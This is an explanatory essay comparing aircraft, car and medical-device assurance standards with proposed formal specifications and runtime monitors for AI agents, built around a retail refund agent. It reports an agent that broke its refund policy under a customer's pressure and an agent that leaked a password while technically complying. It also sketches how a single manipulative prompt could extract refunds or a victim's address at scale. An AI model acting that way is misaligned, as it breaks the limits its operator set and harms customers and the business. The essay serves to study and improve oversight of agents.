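# Behaviour specifications and runtime verification as assurance standards for AI agents, compared with aviation, automotive and medical-device standards

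## What assurance standards do and what is proposed for AI agents

An assurance standard sets out what evidence must exist before people rely on a system that they did not build and cannot easily inspect. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices have worked under such standards for years. Researchers now propose something similar for AI agents. In these systems, a language model chooses actions, such as reading a customer's record or moving money, and acts on the results over many steps. The researchers propose a formal statement of what the agent may do and a monitor that checks that the agent follows it while running.

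A retailer's customer-service agent that can look up orders and issue refunds is a convenient example, partly because companies already sell such agents. AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) describes agents in Amazon's call-centre product that look up an order, process a refund and update the customer's record with no human involved. (MCP is a common format for connecting language models to outside tools.) Wheatley's *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (2026) reports a more ambitious version that verifies the order, confirms that the wrong item arrived, produces a return address and issues the refund. A person steps in only when the refund exceeds the company's pre-approved limit or the case needs human judgment.

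A customer, an insurer pricing the retailer's losses, or a second retailer considering the same product may have to decide whether to rely on this agent. A demonstration would give them little evidence of its reliability. AWS gives one reliability figure, more than 90% accuracy at guessing why a customer is calling. A wrong guess wastes only a few seconds, but the same error rate would be unacceptable for refunds.

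A written policy helps more. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a public set of tests for customer-service agents, includes a plain-English policy typical of what a retailer would write. The agent must identify the customer by email, or by name and zip code, even if the customer volunteers a user ID. It must list the details of any change to an order and get an explicit yes. It may help only one customer per conversation, and it hands over to a human only requests outside its powers.

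An agent may not follow the policy it is given. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested agents whose instructions contained such a policy, including a rule that refunds go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. A simulated customer who had paid by credit card insisted on PayPal and threatened to complain. Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of the strongest models, tried to send the refund to PayPal. Newer models presumably do this less often, but the stranger would still want to know how much less often and who had checked.

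Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will avoid certain harmful behaviours, or show them only very rarely, say once in a million demands. For the most critical computer-controlled systems, the figure is nearer one in a billion. In their view, making an agent more reliable does not assure it unless someone can justify a bound on how often it fails, with evidence that others can inspect.

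They also reserve assurance for systems whose harms have to be rare. A refund agent may be such a system even though one misdirected refund costs little, because wording that extracts a refund from one copy of the agent may well work on every other copy, and an order record contains somebody's home address. Safety standards account for differences in severity by assigning an integrity level, a grade of required evidence that rises with the severity of failure.

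### Specifications, traces and monitors

The US Food and Drug Administration's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), which explains the agency's medical-device rules, describes a specification as "a document that states requirements", usually with the means of checking whether a product meets them. A behaviour specification covers what a system must, may and must not do, and it is formal when a machine can check it. Kamath and colleagues wrote parts of the retail policy as a formal specification. One of their rules lets the agent read an order only after it has successfully looked the customer up by email, and only if the order exists and belongs to the customer.

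Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification was right for the intended use. NASA's systems engineering handbook phrases the first question as "Was the end product realized right?" and the second as "Was the right end product realized?"

The refund rule shows how verification can miss an error that validation would catch. In the formal version by Kamath and colleagues, a refund passes if the payment method matches the original one or if its name contains the text "gift_card". They call this a faithful translation of the policy, but the only gift cards the policy allows are existing ones in the customer's own account. The formal rule would accept any gift card, including a stranger's, unless another rule or the refund tool itself caught the problem. Verifying refunds against the formal rule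 would not reveal this error. Finding it requires validation, which here means comparing the rule with what the retailer wanted.

Verifying a running agent by machine requires a trace, the record of the agent's actions and the results it received. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives a short example from a refund agent. The agent fetches order 4821 and learns that the customer has not yet shipped the return. It checks the return policy, then calls the refund tool for an amount of 127. From the earlier steps, the monitor has kept a pending obligation that the retailer must have received the item before any refund. Because the recorded status is "not shipped", the monitor blocks the call, and the agent plans again and requests confirmation of the return. The refund call was correctly formed, with a real order number and, for all the example shows, the correct amount. It was a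 violation because of the steps that came before it, so a checker that looked only at the call's format would have allowed it.

Runtime verification checks a live system's trace against a formal specification. If the monitor also blocks, changes or delays actions to keep the trace within that specification, this is called runtime enforcement. A monitor that only reports a bad refund after the money has gone is doing verification without enforcement, which may be enough for some purposes, such as an audit.

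*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) combines certification before release with a monitor that re-evaluates every safety property each time the agent acts. If the agent violates a property, the monitor pauses it, rolls back its work or escalates to a person. If the result is inconclusive, the monitor only advances a watchdog counter. Inconclusive results are bound to be common. For example, if a rule requires a refund within a week of every accepted return, an agent that has not issued the refund by day three has neither kept nor broken the rule.

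### What the established standards govern

Some standards apply to a product, such as those that limit the current that may leak from the casing of a heart monitor. Others apply to the development process and specify what developers must do and what records they must keep. A third group covers how an organisation manages itself. This group includes ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for AI management systems from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A company that follows it has an AI policy, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, and internal audits. Certification covers the company's management rather than each action its AI agent takes, so a retailer could deserve its certificate even while its agent sent refunds to the wrong accounts.

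The proposal for agents is closest to a product standard, since it concerns what the agent does. The aviation, automotive and medical standards that people most often cite as models are largely process standards. This difference affects nearly every comparison between them and the proposal.

DO-178C governs software aboard aircraft. RTCA, a US non-profit body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, develop the text through committees drawn from industry and government, and EUROCAE publishes it as ED-12C. The current version dates from December 2011, and RTCA issued a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, on the same day. The document consists of objectives for each stage of the software's life, activities that can satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that shows a developer has done so. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, explains how tightly this binds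 the code at the most demanding level. Every system requirement must lead down through software requirements to source code and tests, and every piece of code must lead back up to a requirement. Code with no requirement behind it counts as a defect in certification even if it works perfectly. (Zietsman is promoting a framework for the instructions that people write for AI systems, and leans on the comparison for that purpose, but the account of traceability is a conventional one.)

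The corresponding standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262. Experts from car makers and their suppliers, who sat on an ISO committee through their national standards bodies, produced the first edition in 2011 and the second in 2018. The standard applies to electrical and electronic systems in production vehicles, from concept to scrapping, and covers hazards that arise when those systems malfunction, such as when a braking computer fails to respond. It does not cover a camera that works as designed but mistakes a white lorry for the sky, and the industry later wrote a separate standard, ISO 21448, for such cases.

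IEC 62304, published in 2006 and amended in 2015, governs the life cycle of medical-device software, including software that is itself the device. It requires the software developer to run a risk-management process alongside development under ISO 14971, which is now in its third edition and covers devices of every kind. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates and controls the risks, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and keeps collecting information after the device goes on sale. Medical-device standards deal with use in the field more than aviation and automotive standards do, because a device that meets its design can still harm patients when a tired nurse operates it.

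### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

These documents are not laws, and RTCA and ISO cannot ground an aircraft or stop the sale of a car. Regulators can, and they use that power to back the standards in several ways.

Aviation regulators accept a standard as one way to comply with their rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of meeting the airworthiness regulations for software. The circular is not mandatory, but an applicant who chooses this route must follow it in all applicable respects. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), from the European regulator EASA, takes the same position. It adds that an alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety and that EASA must approve it for the particular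 product, so an applicant would need a strong reason to choose one.

Car regulation varies by country. In the European Union, and in many other countries that apply United Nations vehicle regulations, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before the maker may sell it. ISO 26262 plays an indirect role in this process. For example, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping requires the assessors who examine a system's safety to be competent in ISO 26262. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards without prior approval, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration tests samples afterwards and can order recalls. The federal standards do not require ISO 26262, so its influence there comes mainly from contracts between car makers and suppliers, and from the prospect of a court asking what a careful manufacturer would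 have done.

The FDA keeps a public list of consensus standards that it recognises, including IEC 62304 and ISO 14971. A manufacturer applying to sell a device can declare conformity with a listed standard. The FDA describes its own guidance documents as recommendations that generally create no enforceable duties. Regulators can also write a standard into law. ISO 13485, on quality management for device makers, became binding in the United States in February 2026, when a rule that incorporates it by reference took effect. In the European Union, once the European Commission has listed a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product conforming to it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. Manufacturers may show compliance in another way, but they then bear the burden of proof.

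Standards bodies are now drafting documents for AI agents. How much those documents matter in practice will depend on which of these routes lawmakers choose.

### The proposal for agents, and what strains it

The strongest version of the proposal relies very little on the language model. The retailer specifies in machine-checkable form what the refund agent must, may and must not do. Before release, an analyser searches the agent's instructions, tools and policies for ways a bad trace could arise. Barke and Murali give the example of an agent that is prompted to issue refunds but has no tool for checking whether the returned item has arrived. After release, a monitor between the model and the tools checks every consequential action before it takes effect and blocks those that break the rules. The stranger then needs to examine only the specification, the monitor and the record, without having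 to understand the model. Engineers can build and check all three by conventional means.

Bloomfield and Rushby trace this approach to the way engineers handled off-the-shelf software of uncertain origin in critical systems, where they surrounded it with simpler guards that they could assure. They argue that this architecture can give strong assurance for the whole system with only weak assumptions about the AI inside it. They are much more sceptical of schemes that aim to guarantee the safety of the AI itself, and call the proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative.

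*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes adding a cryptographic proof of compliance. A refund, for example, could carry a short proof that it satisfied the formal rule, so an outsider would not have to take the retailer's word for it. The paper acknowledges that the proof covers only the rule as somebody encoded it, and the cryptographic scheme was still under development. *Agents as Software* is an essay that sets out a research agenda and reports no measurements. Formal methods have a longer history in robots and other autonomous machines, but even there, *System-level verification*, guidance from the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, treats testing as the main source of evidence and formal verification as an alternative on which developers still need guidance.

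Two features of agents make the proposal harder to apply. The first is that their behaviour is learned from data. DO-178C requires code to be traceable to requirements, but no engineer wrote the part of the model that decides whether a customer deserves a refund, so there is no line of code to trace. Zietsman quotes a European aviation report on neural networks, which found that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". A monitor avoids much of this difficulty by treating the model as untrusted, but applying the monitor's rules can still depend on learned behaviour. For example, a rule may require explicit confirmation, and whether a customer who types "go on then" has given it is a matter of interpretation. If a second language model makes that judgement, the monitor depends on the same kind of component it was meant to guard against. Barke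 and Murali make the same point with a cooking agent that has to decide whether food is rotten.

The other feature is that the tasks are open-ended. The designers of a flight-control computer know what it is for and roughly what signals it will receive, whereas customers can type anything to a refund agent. An agent may also revise its own memory, plans or instructions as it runs, so it can change after it has been assessed. A specification written in advance can miss failures that nobody foresaw. In another example from Barke and Murali, the specification requires an agent to read an email before replying to it. An agent that reads the email, leaks a password and then replies has complied, because nobody thought to write a rule about passwords. One remedy is to forbid every action that the specification does not expressly allow. This is feasible for a refund agent with a dozen tools, but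 much harder for an agent that writes and runs its own code, because the list of its possible actions has no obvious end.

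## Setting how much evidence a system needs

A flight-control computer needs more checking than a cabin reading light. The standards for aircraft, cars and medical devices each have a procedure for deciding how much more. Engineers ask what would happen if a function failed, grade the consequences, and look up the work required for that grade. They can do this before anyone decides how to build the function, so in principle the procedure also works for a component that nobody fully understands.

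### Aviation: failure conditions and assurance levels

Aviation engineers start from failure conditions, which describe an effect on the aircraft and the people aboard, whatever the cause. For example, "the pilots lose all airspeed readings" is a failure condition, and a blocked sensor is one possible cause. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which advises makers of large aeroplanes on the safety rule for onboard systems, sorts these conditions into five classes and limits how often each may occur. The class also determines the design assurance level of the software involved, a letter from A to E. DO-178C sets how many objectives the developer must meet for each level.

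| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
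| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | about 10⁻³ or less | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no limit | E | 0 |

The largest jump in workload comes between levels D and C. At level D, testers check the program against its high-level requirements, and source code review becomes mandatory only from level C upwards. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires someone independent of the developer to do the checking for 30 objectives, against 18 at level B, and the tests must exercise the code's logic more thoroughly.

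The probabilities in the table apply to failure conditions of the aircraft's systems, and engineers calculate them largely from the failure rates of physical parts. DO-178C assigns no failure probability to software at any level. The level indicates how much care went into the software and cannot be converted into a failure rate, so level A does not mean that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

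The FAA says it accepts this because a complex system has too many states to test exhaustively. The applicant therefore relies on a disciplined development process to keep errors out, and the process is stricter where an error would do more harm. Even where the billion-hour figure applies, the FAA does not treat it as sufficient. No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, and the FAA generally regards a purely numerical argument as inadequate because the inputs are too uncertain.

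The 10⁻⁹ figure came from the accident record. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European advisory text, put the historical risk of a serious accident from operational and airframe causes at about one per million flight hours. Regulators attributed roughly a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems, which gave a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that they then assumed a large aircraft has about 100 potentially fatal failure conditions, a round number, and divided the target equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. Nobody has a comparable record for AI agents, so a standard that applied 10⁻⁹ to them would lack the reasoning behind the number.

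### Cars: severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 includes a separate rating for whether the people involved could still avert the harm. Analysts rate each combination of a malfunction and a driving situation on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, which is how often drivers are in that situation, runs from E0 to E4. Controllability runs from C0, where practically anyone could cope, to C3, where fewer than 90% of drivers or others involved could avoid the harm. Together, the three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D. D is the strictest level, whereas in aviation the strictest is A. Combinations rated below A need only ordinary quality management.

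Suppose both headlights fail on an unlit country road at night. The car may hit a tree or a pedestrian at speed, so severity is S3. An analyst might judge that drivers spend between 1% and 10% of their time on such roads in the dark, so exposure is E3. Most drivers would brake and steer to the side, but perhaps one in twenty would fail to, so controllability is C2. The standard gives the resulting level in a table, but adding the three digits gives the same answer. A total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. The headlight failure totals 8, so the developer must meet the requirements for level B.

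Changing any one judgement would change the level. It would rise to C if drivers spent more than a tenth of their time on dark roads, which would raise exposure to E4, or if fewer than 90% of drivers could stop safely. Two competent analysts could easily disagree about that percentage, so assessors closely examine the reasons behind each rating. As in aviation, the numerical failure targets that accompany the stricter levels cover random hardware faults but not software.

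### Medical devices: assume the software fails

ISO 14971 requires device makers to estimate risk by combining the severity of a harm with its probability, and the makers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Probability is hard to estimate for software, because a bug is either present or absent and nobody knows which rare input will trigger it. IEC 62304 avoids this problem by having makers classify software on the assumption that it will fail. Software is class A if its failure cannot lead to unacceptable risk. If it can, the software is class B when the failure could cause only non-serious injury, and class C when it could cause death or serious injury. Class C applies until the maker assigns a class. Class B requires an architectural design, which class A does not, and class C also requires a detailed design for each unit of code.

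A second edition of IEC 62304 has been in preparation for years, and drafts from 2025 would replace the three classes with two levels of process rigour.

The maker may consider protection outside the software when choosing the class. A program that controls an infusion pump and could deliver a fatal dose belongs in class C, but it may belong in class A if a separate mechanical valve limits the flow to a harmless rate. ISO 26262 similarly lets car makers divide a level D requirement between two sufficiently independent parts. One part can drop to ordinary quality management if the other meets level D in full. Aircraft designers can also lower the level of one item when an independent item protects against its failure.

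The proposal for agents depends on this kind of allowance, because the monitor meets the grade that the language model would otherwise have to meet. The two must then fail independently, so a monitor that consults the same language model would not qualify.

### How regulators limit learned components

In guidance from March 2024, the aviation regulator EASA said it would initially accept machine learning only where no learned item needs level A or B. For models trained on unlabelled data, it allows only level D. EASA explains that experience is limited and that, for several of the hardest objectives, nobody has yet established an acceptable way to show compliance. These restrictions reflect the evidence available and do not imply that neural networks fail more often than other software. For now, EASA also does not allow levels to be lowered for items inside the learned part of a system.

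EASA grades AI systems on a second scale, by the role left to the human. At Level 1 the system helps a person perceive or understand a situation (1A) or choose what to do (1B), but the person decides and acts. At Level 2 the system can select and carry out actions, in cooperation (2A) or closer collaboration (2B) with a person who keeps full oversight and can override it. At Level 3 the system has full authority, with a person monitoring remotely (3A) or no person involved (3B). EASA (2026) has since added a Level 0 for background information processing with no link to a decision. Each system therefore has one grade for the harm it could do and another for the authority it holds. A system that only advises a pilot can still be critical if the pilot has no way to notice bad advice.

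The 2024 guidance stopped at Level 2, but a draft that EASA (2026) put out for comment until August extends it to Level 3. The agency's proposed rules of November 2025 keep the limit on criticality, which EASA describes in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, as a deliberate boundary for the initial period. Industry has taken a similar position. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that the first edition of a joint European and American standard for machine learning in aircraft, planned for mid-2026, covers only levels C and D because the working group could not agree on guidance for A and B.

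The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets no such ceiling in advance. The agency prefers to gain experience on functions whose failure would be minor, then move to more critical ones project by project. It expects that existing methods for determining a level will work for learned components. It finds it difficult to analyse later how a component might fail, since a neural network's odd behaviour may be impossible to identify beforehand.

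An early test of this approach was a cruise-level adviser from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace. It recommends the best altitude to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of a slower conventional algorithm. Because the pilot makes the decision, a failure would have only minor effects, so the adviser fell into level D. Collins described the network, the conditions for its use, the training data and the test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper setting out how such evidence could satisfy the rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, say this demonstrates that existing processes can certify machine learning. However, the FAA approved only the means of showing compliance, which comes before approval of a product for sale.

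Collins deliberately chose an undemanding function, an altitude adviser that a pilot can ignore. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that the company's Kyle Ford told an industry panel that "the goal was to test the certification path itself" and that the work with the FAA took over a year. A retailer that replaces its language model every few months will need a quicker process, even for a low grade.

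### Classifying the refund agent

The retailer's refund agent would be level E in the aviation table, with no objectives to meet, because a misdirected refund injures nobody. The result would be much the same under the car standard. ISO 14971 fits better because its definition of harm includes damage to property, but a standard for agents would still need its own severity classes, covering at least money, privacy and the loss of services people depend on. Somebody would have to decide how many stolen refunds are as bad as one leaked address, and engineers have no special authority to make that judgement.

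Even without an agreed scale, the method identifies much of what determines the grade. Suppose a retailer uses one language model in three ways. In the first, the agent can only tell a logged-in customer where a parcel is, and its worst mistake is a wrong delivery date. In the second, it drafts refunds for a clerk to approve. In the third, it issues refunds of up to $100 by itself and can read and change customers' addresses. Someone who finds a prompt that gets a refund could repeat it in 5,000 conversations overnight and take $500,000. Another person could get the address of a former partner who moved away to escape them.

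The model is identical in all three cases, so the grade must depend on the tools and permissions around it. A better model would make the bad outcomes less frequent but no less severe, and under the medical rule of assuming failure it would not change the class. Changing a permission could change the class. If the lookup tool returned only the town, the agent could not reveal a street address even if a customer fooled it. A total daily limit on refunds would reduce the half-million-dollar loss to a minor one.

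Reversibility matters for the same reason. A retailer that holds every refund for a day before paying can cancel the bad ones, but money sent by instant transfer may be gone within minutes. Nobody can undo the disclosure of an address. A sensible classification would therefore grade each tool separately, and it might well rank the address lookup above the refund tool even though the lookup moves no money.

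Under the car standard's idea of controllability, a human supervisor may count for less than the retailer hopes. A driver whose headlights fail can see that something is wrong and has a few seconds to react. An agent may look up an order, approve a refund and send the money before a supervisor has read the customer's first message, and one supervisor may be watching dozens of conversations. On the car scale that is C3, even if a supervisor is formally assigned. In the Amazon product described earlier, nobody can stop a mistaken routine refund below the company's limit.

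On EASA's scale, an agent that drafts refunds for a clerk would be at Level 1B, and one that pays them unsupervised would be at Level 3B. A retailer might claim Level 2 for the second agent because a supervisor has an override button. That claim should depend on whether the supervisor can use the button in time. EASA warns authorities that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The one-day hold on refunds would also help here, because it gives the supervisor time to act. Requiring a clerk's approval also allows time to intervene, provided the clerk has time to look at each case.

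### Agents with no fixed purpose

This procedure assumes that somebody can say what the agent is for, but critics can fairly object that a general-purpose agent has no fixed intended use. The same product may answer emails and reconfigure a company's servers. If the hazards depend on the use and the use is open-ended, no analyst can list the hazards, and the procedure fails at its first step.

The usual reply is to classify the deployment. Engineers already treat other general-purpose parts this way. A microcontroller may end up in a toy or in a braking system, so under ISO 26262 its supplier can develop it for an assumed use and level, and the car maker must check that the assumptions hold in the car. The FAA also takes context into account. It suggests that level D may be appropriate for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control of a small drone, whereas the same failure on an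 airliner would normally require level A.

EASA seems to be heading the same way with language models. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the draft guidance, the agency considers artificial general intelligence impossible to certify at present but may accept off-the-shelf language models for narrow tasks in the aircraft, under strict limits on criticality.

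The reply works well for the refund agent but less well for an agent with a command line, a web browser and an employee's passwords, because that agent's deployment is nearly as open as the model itself. An analyst can still classify the agent by the worst thing its permissions allow, but the grade will usually be high, and nobody yet knows how to produce the evidence a high grade requires. The company then has to remove permissions until the grade drops to one it can meet, which also removes much of what made the agent attractive. The remaining restrictions must constrain the agent as well as its users. If an agent that writes code could find a way around a restriction, the restriction itself needs evidence that matches the harm it is meant to prevent.

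Classifying each deployment separately also overlooks the combined loss from a fault that many deployments share, which is less of a problem in aviation. The FAA's strictest probability class covers the whole operational life of all aeroplanes of a type, so a shared design fault counts against the entire fleet. Ten thousand retailers could each correctly classify their refund agent as low-risk while all relying on the same model. A wording that tricked one agent might trick the rest the same day, and no retailer's classification would include the combined loss. The model's supplier is better placed to assess that loss, but a scheme that grades only deployments would not require it to do so.

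## Writing an agent's required behaviour as checkable rules

Evidence that a system meets its requirements is only as good as those requirements, so reviewers under DO-178C examine the requirements as well as the tests. Each software requirement must be accurate, unambiguous, verifiable, detailed enough to build from, and traceable to a requirement of the aircraft system. The requirements must also not contradict one another.

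### Prompts and published documents as requirements

A refund agent's requirements usually sit in its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the language model before any customer writes. Kamath and colleagues reprint the full retail policy they used as a prompt. Some of its clauses would satisfy an aviation reviewer, such as the rules that the agent may cancel an order only while its status is "pending" and may make only one tool call at a time. Other clauses are too vague to pass. No test can verify that the agent must "be cautious" before changing the items in an order, and it is unclear whether the rule that the agent may use the exchange tool only once applies per order or per conversation.

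The clause requiring the agent to refuse requests about other customers also conflicts with the clause requiring it to transfer requests it cannot handle to a human. In one test, a simulated customer asked to return a laptop from a stranger's order, and the agent eventually transferred her to a human. The policy doesn't specify which clause takes priority, so it is unclear whether the agent complied.

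Instructions for coding agents have similar problems. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) split the instruction files of 64 popular software projects into 2,116 statements, of which 1,361 were policies that required, forbade or set conditions on an action. About 17% of these policies concerned only reasoning, communication or style, so a monitor that observes activity on the computer could not check them. Of the rest, only 26.4% spelled out every command and file they relied on. For example, an instruction to run the full test suite before committing code is incomplete if it does not name the command that runs the suite. Language models did most of the labelling and people checked a sample of 100 statements, so the percentages are approximate, but the shortfall is large.

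AI companies also publish documents on how their models should behave in general. OpenAI's Model Spec, first released in 2024, handles conflicting instructions better than most prompts because it ranks them. OpenAI's rules override the developer's, and the developer's override the user's, so the retailer's refund policy takes priority over a customer's demand for PayPal. The Model Spec also includes example conversations with better and worse replies, which help readers interpret vague clauses.

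In its January 2026 constitution for Claude models, Anthropic sets a few absolute prohibitions but mostly explains why it wants certain behaviour and relies on the model's judgement. It acknowledges that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, but prefers judgement for most matters because people writing rules often fail to anticipate a situation.

Neither document would qualify as a set of DO-178C requirements, because two careful readers can disagree about whether a reply complied and the clauses do not trace to any code. Neither company wrote its document for that purpose. The documents are more useful for validation, because when a formal rule produces an odd result, engineers can check the prose to see what the company wanted.

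### Rules for single actions and for sequences

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, offer one of the simplest formal languages for agents. A rule has a trigger (an event such as an attempted payment), a check (the conditions that make the event a violation) and an enforcement (the response). A refund rule for the retailer could look like this:

```
rule @refund_destination
trigger issue_refund
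check   !is_original_method
        !is_own_gift_card
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The rule fires when the agent tries to issue a refund and both conditions hold, so the check describes what is forbidden. Instead of stopping the agent, a rule can make the language model reconsider, run an action chosen in advance, or ask the user for approval. Wang and colleagues use user approval in their example of a payment to somebody outside the family. User approval would be a poor choice for refunds, because the user is the customer asking for the money.

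Most of the work is in writing the functions that the rule calls. The condition `is_own_gift_card`, for example, is ordinary program code that somebody has to write to check the customer's account. If it only searched for the words "gift card", it would repeat the error described earlier. An assessor therefore has to examine these functions as closely as the rules that call them.

Other requirements depend on what the agent did before. Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built, has a language for these. Its rule that the agent must authenticate a customer before reading an order looks roughly like this:

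```
Before( read_order(o), true,
        u = find_customer(email),
        u ≠ "not found" and owner(o) = u )
```

The word "true" means that the rule applies to every order. Agent-C translates the rule into a first-order logic statement about positions in the trace. For every position t at which the agent reads an order o, there must be an earlier position t′ at which it looked up and found the customer who owns o. An automatic solver then checks whether the next proposed action would break the rule.

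Engineers often write ordering rules in temporal logic, which replaces explicit positions with symbols for "always" and "at some earlier point". The simplest version of the authentication rule is

G (read_order → O customer_found)

where G means always and O means once in the past. This version is too weak, because it does not connect the order with the customer. A thief could authenticate under his own name and then read a stranger's order. Kamath and colleagues saw this happen when they encoded the retail policy in AgentSpec for comparison. The agent authenticated one customer and then tried to open an order belonging to another. Preventing this takes a richer temporal logic that can carry values, such as a customer's ID, from one step to the next. Agent-C's language is close to a logic of that kind.

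A correct rule can still leave part of the policy unenforced. The authentication rule would let the agent look up Alice, read her order, then look up Bob and read his, although the policy allows only one customer per conversation. A second rule could forbid two lookups with different email addresses, but it would also block a customer who mistyped the address the first time. To exempt failed lookups, the rule would have to refer to their results, which Agent-C allows only in "before" rules.

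The explicit "yes" that the policy requires before a return is even harder to check, because a customer's typed reply is not a tool call and so does not appear in the trace. Kamath and colleagues added a tool for the agent to record that the customer has confirmed, and their rules require that record before the action. The record proves only that the language model called the tool. It also contains just the type of action and an ID, so an agent could get a yes for returning one item and then return three. The language that Zheng and colleagues designed can express the stricter condition that something has happened *since* a given event. They use it to require that tests ran after the latest edit, and a retailer could use it to require a confirmation after the latest change to the refund.

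Some policy languages cannot express rules about the order of events. Cedar, an authorisation language from AWS, evaluates each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) chose Cedar because engineers can read it and software can check it for contradictions, but they acknowledge that it limits rules about sequences. A retailer using Cedar would need another program to record who had authenticated and include that information in every request.

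### Contracts and acceptable outcomes

The authentication rule ensures that the agent reads only orders belonging to the customer it looked up, but not that this customer is the person typing. Under the retail policy, an email address is enough to identify a customer, and a former partner trying to find the customer's new home address very probably knows their email address.

Writing the rule as a contract shows the weakness. A contract pairs an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee that holds when the assumption is true. Here the guarantee is that nobody sees another person's order, and the assumptions are that only the customer would supply the customer's email address and that the database lists the right owner. Kamath and colleagues add the assumption that no other process changes the data while the agent works. If any of these assumptions is false, the guarantee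 no longer holds, even if the agent has followed the rule perfectly, so an assessor has to ask who checked each one.

Programmers have written contracts between pieces of software since the 1980s. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) adapts them to agents, whose tasks rarely have a single correct output. Suppose a customer wants a refund for a returned kettle, and the warehouse system does not respond when the agent checks whether the kettle has arrived. Paying would be wrong, and so would telling the customer that the kettle is missing. The agent could say that it cannot confirm the return yet, or it could pass the case to a person. Song's contracts list acceptable outcomes such as these, and any of them counts as success, however the agent words it. The contracts also distinguish a search that found nothing from a search that failed, so a timeout is never treated as a negative result.

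An agent could satisfy such a contract by passing every case to a person, so Song sets separate targets for safety and usefulness. In the template contract, the agent must obey the safety rules in every repeated trial and reach the right ordinary outcome at least 95% of the time.

Each rule in Song's scheme has a permanent identifier, and every test and production record cites the identifiers of the rules it concerns. This resembles the traceability that DO-178C demands, except that rules are traced to the agent's observable behaviour instead of its code. Song illustrates the method with constructed examples and reports no controlled experiment, so whether it produces better agents is still unknown. Even so, the identifiers require little effort, and without them an assessor cannot easily find the untested parts of a policy.

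### A standard that leaves the numbers open

The car industry has already standardised part of a contract. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules meant to keep an automated car from causing a crash. One of them gives the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

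Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f is the speed of the front car and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula covers the case where the front car suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking expected of it. The rear car keeps accelerating at a until it responds, then brakes at b_min, the least braking it is certain to apply.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². During the half-second response the rear car covers 10.4 m and accelerates to 21.5 m/s. It then needs another 57.8 m to stop, while the front car stops in 25 m. The rear car must therefore start about 43 m behind.

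The required distance depends heavily on the assumptions. If the front car might brake at 10 m/s², the distance rises to 48 m. If the developer assumes the front car will never brake harder than 6 m/s², 35 m is enough, so the car behind can follow more closely and annoy fewer drivers behind it.

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, sets out which assumptions about other road users a safety model has to include in a range of driving situations, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. It does not fix the values of these assumptions or require developers to use Mobileye's formulas, so developers and regulators still have to settle whether 6 or 10 m/s² is reasonable. But developers do have to state the number where a regulator can find it and object to it.

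A standard for refund agents could work the same way. It would require every specification to state who might know a customer's email address, how old the order data may be, and how often one person can try again after a refusal. The retailer would choose the values, and an insurer could use them to compare two agents. The comparison with cars is weaker when it comes to guarantees. Braking distances follow from physics, and engineers can measure a car's brakes on a test track, but nobody has a formula for how persuasive a customer can be. The agent's guarantee therefore has to come from permissions and monitors that work however persuasive the customer is.

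### Having a language model write the rules

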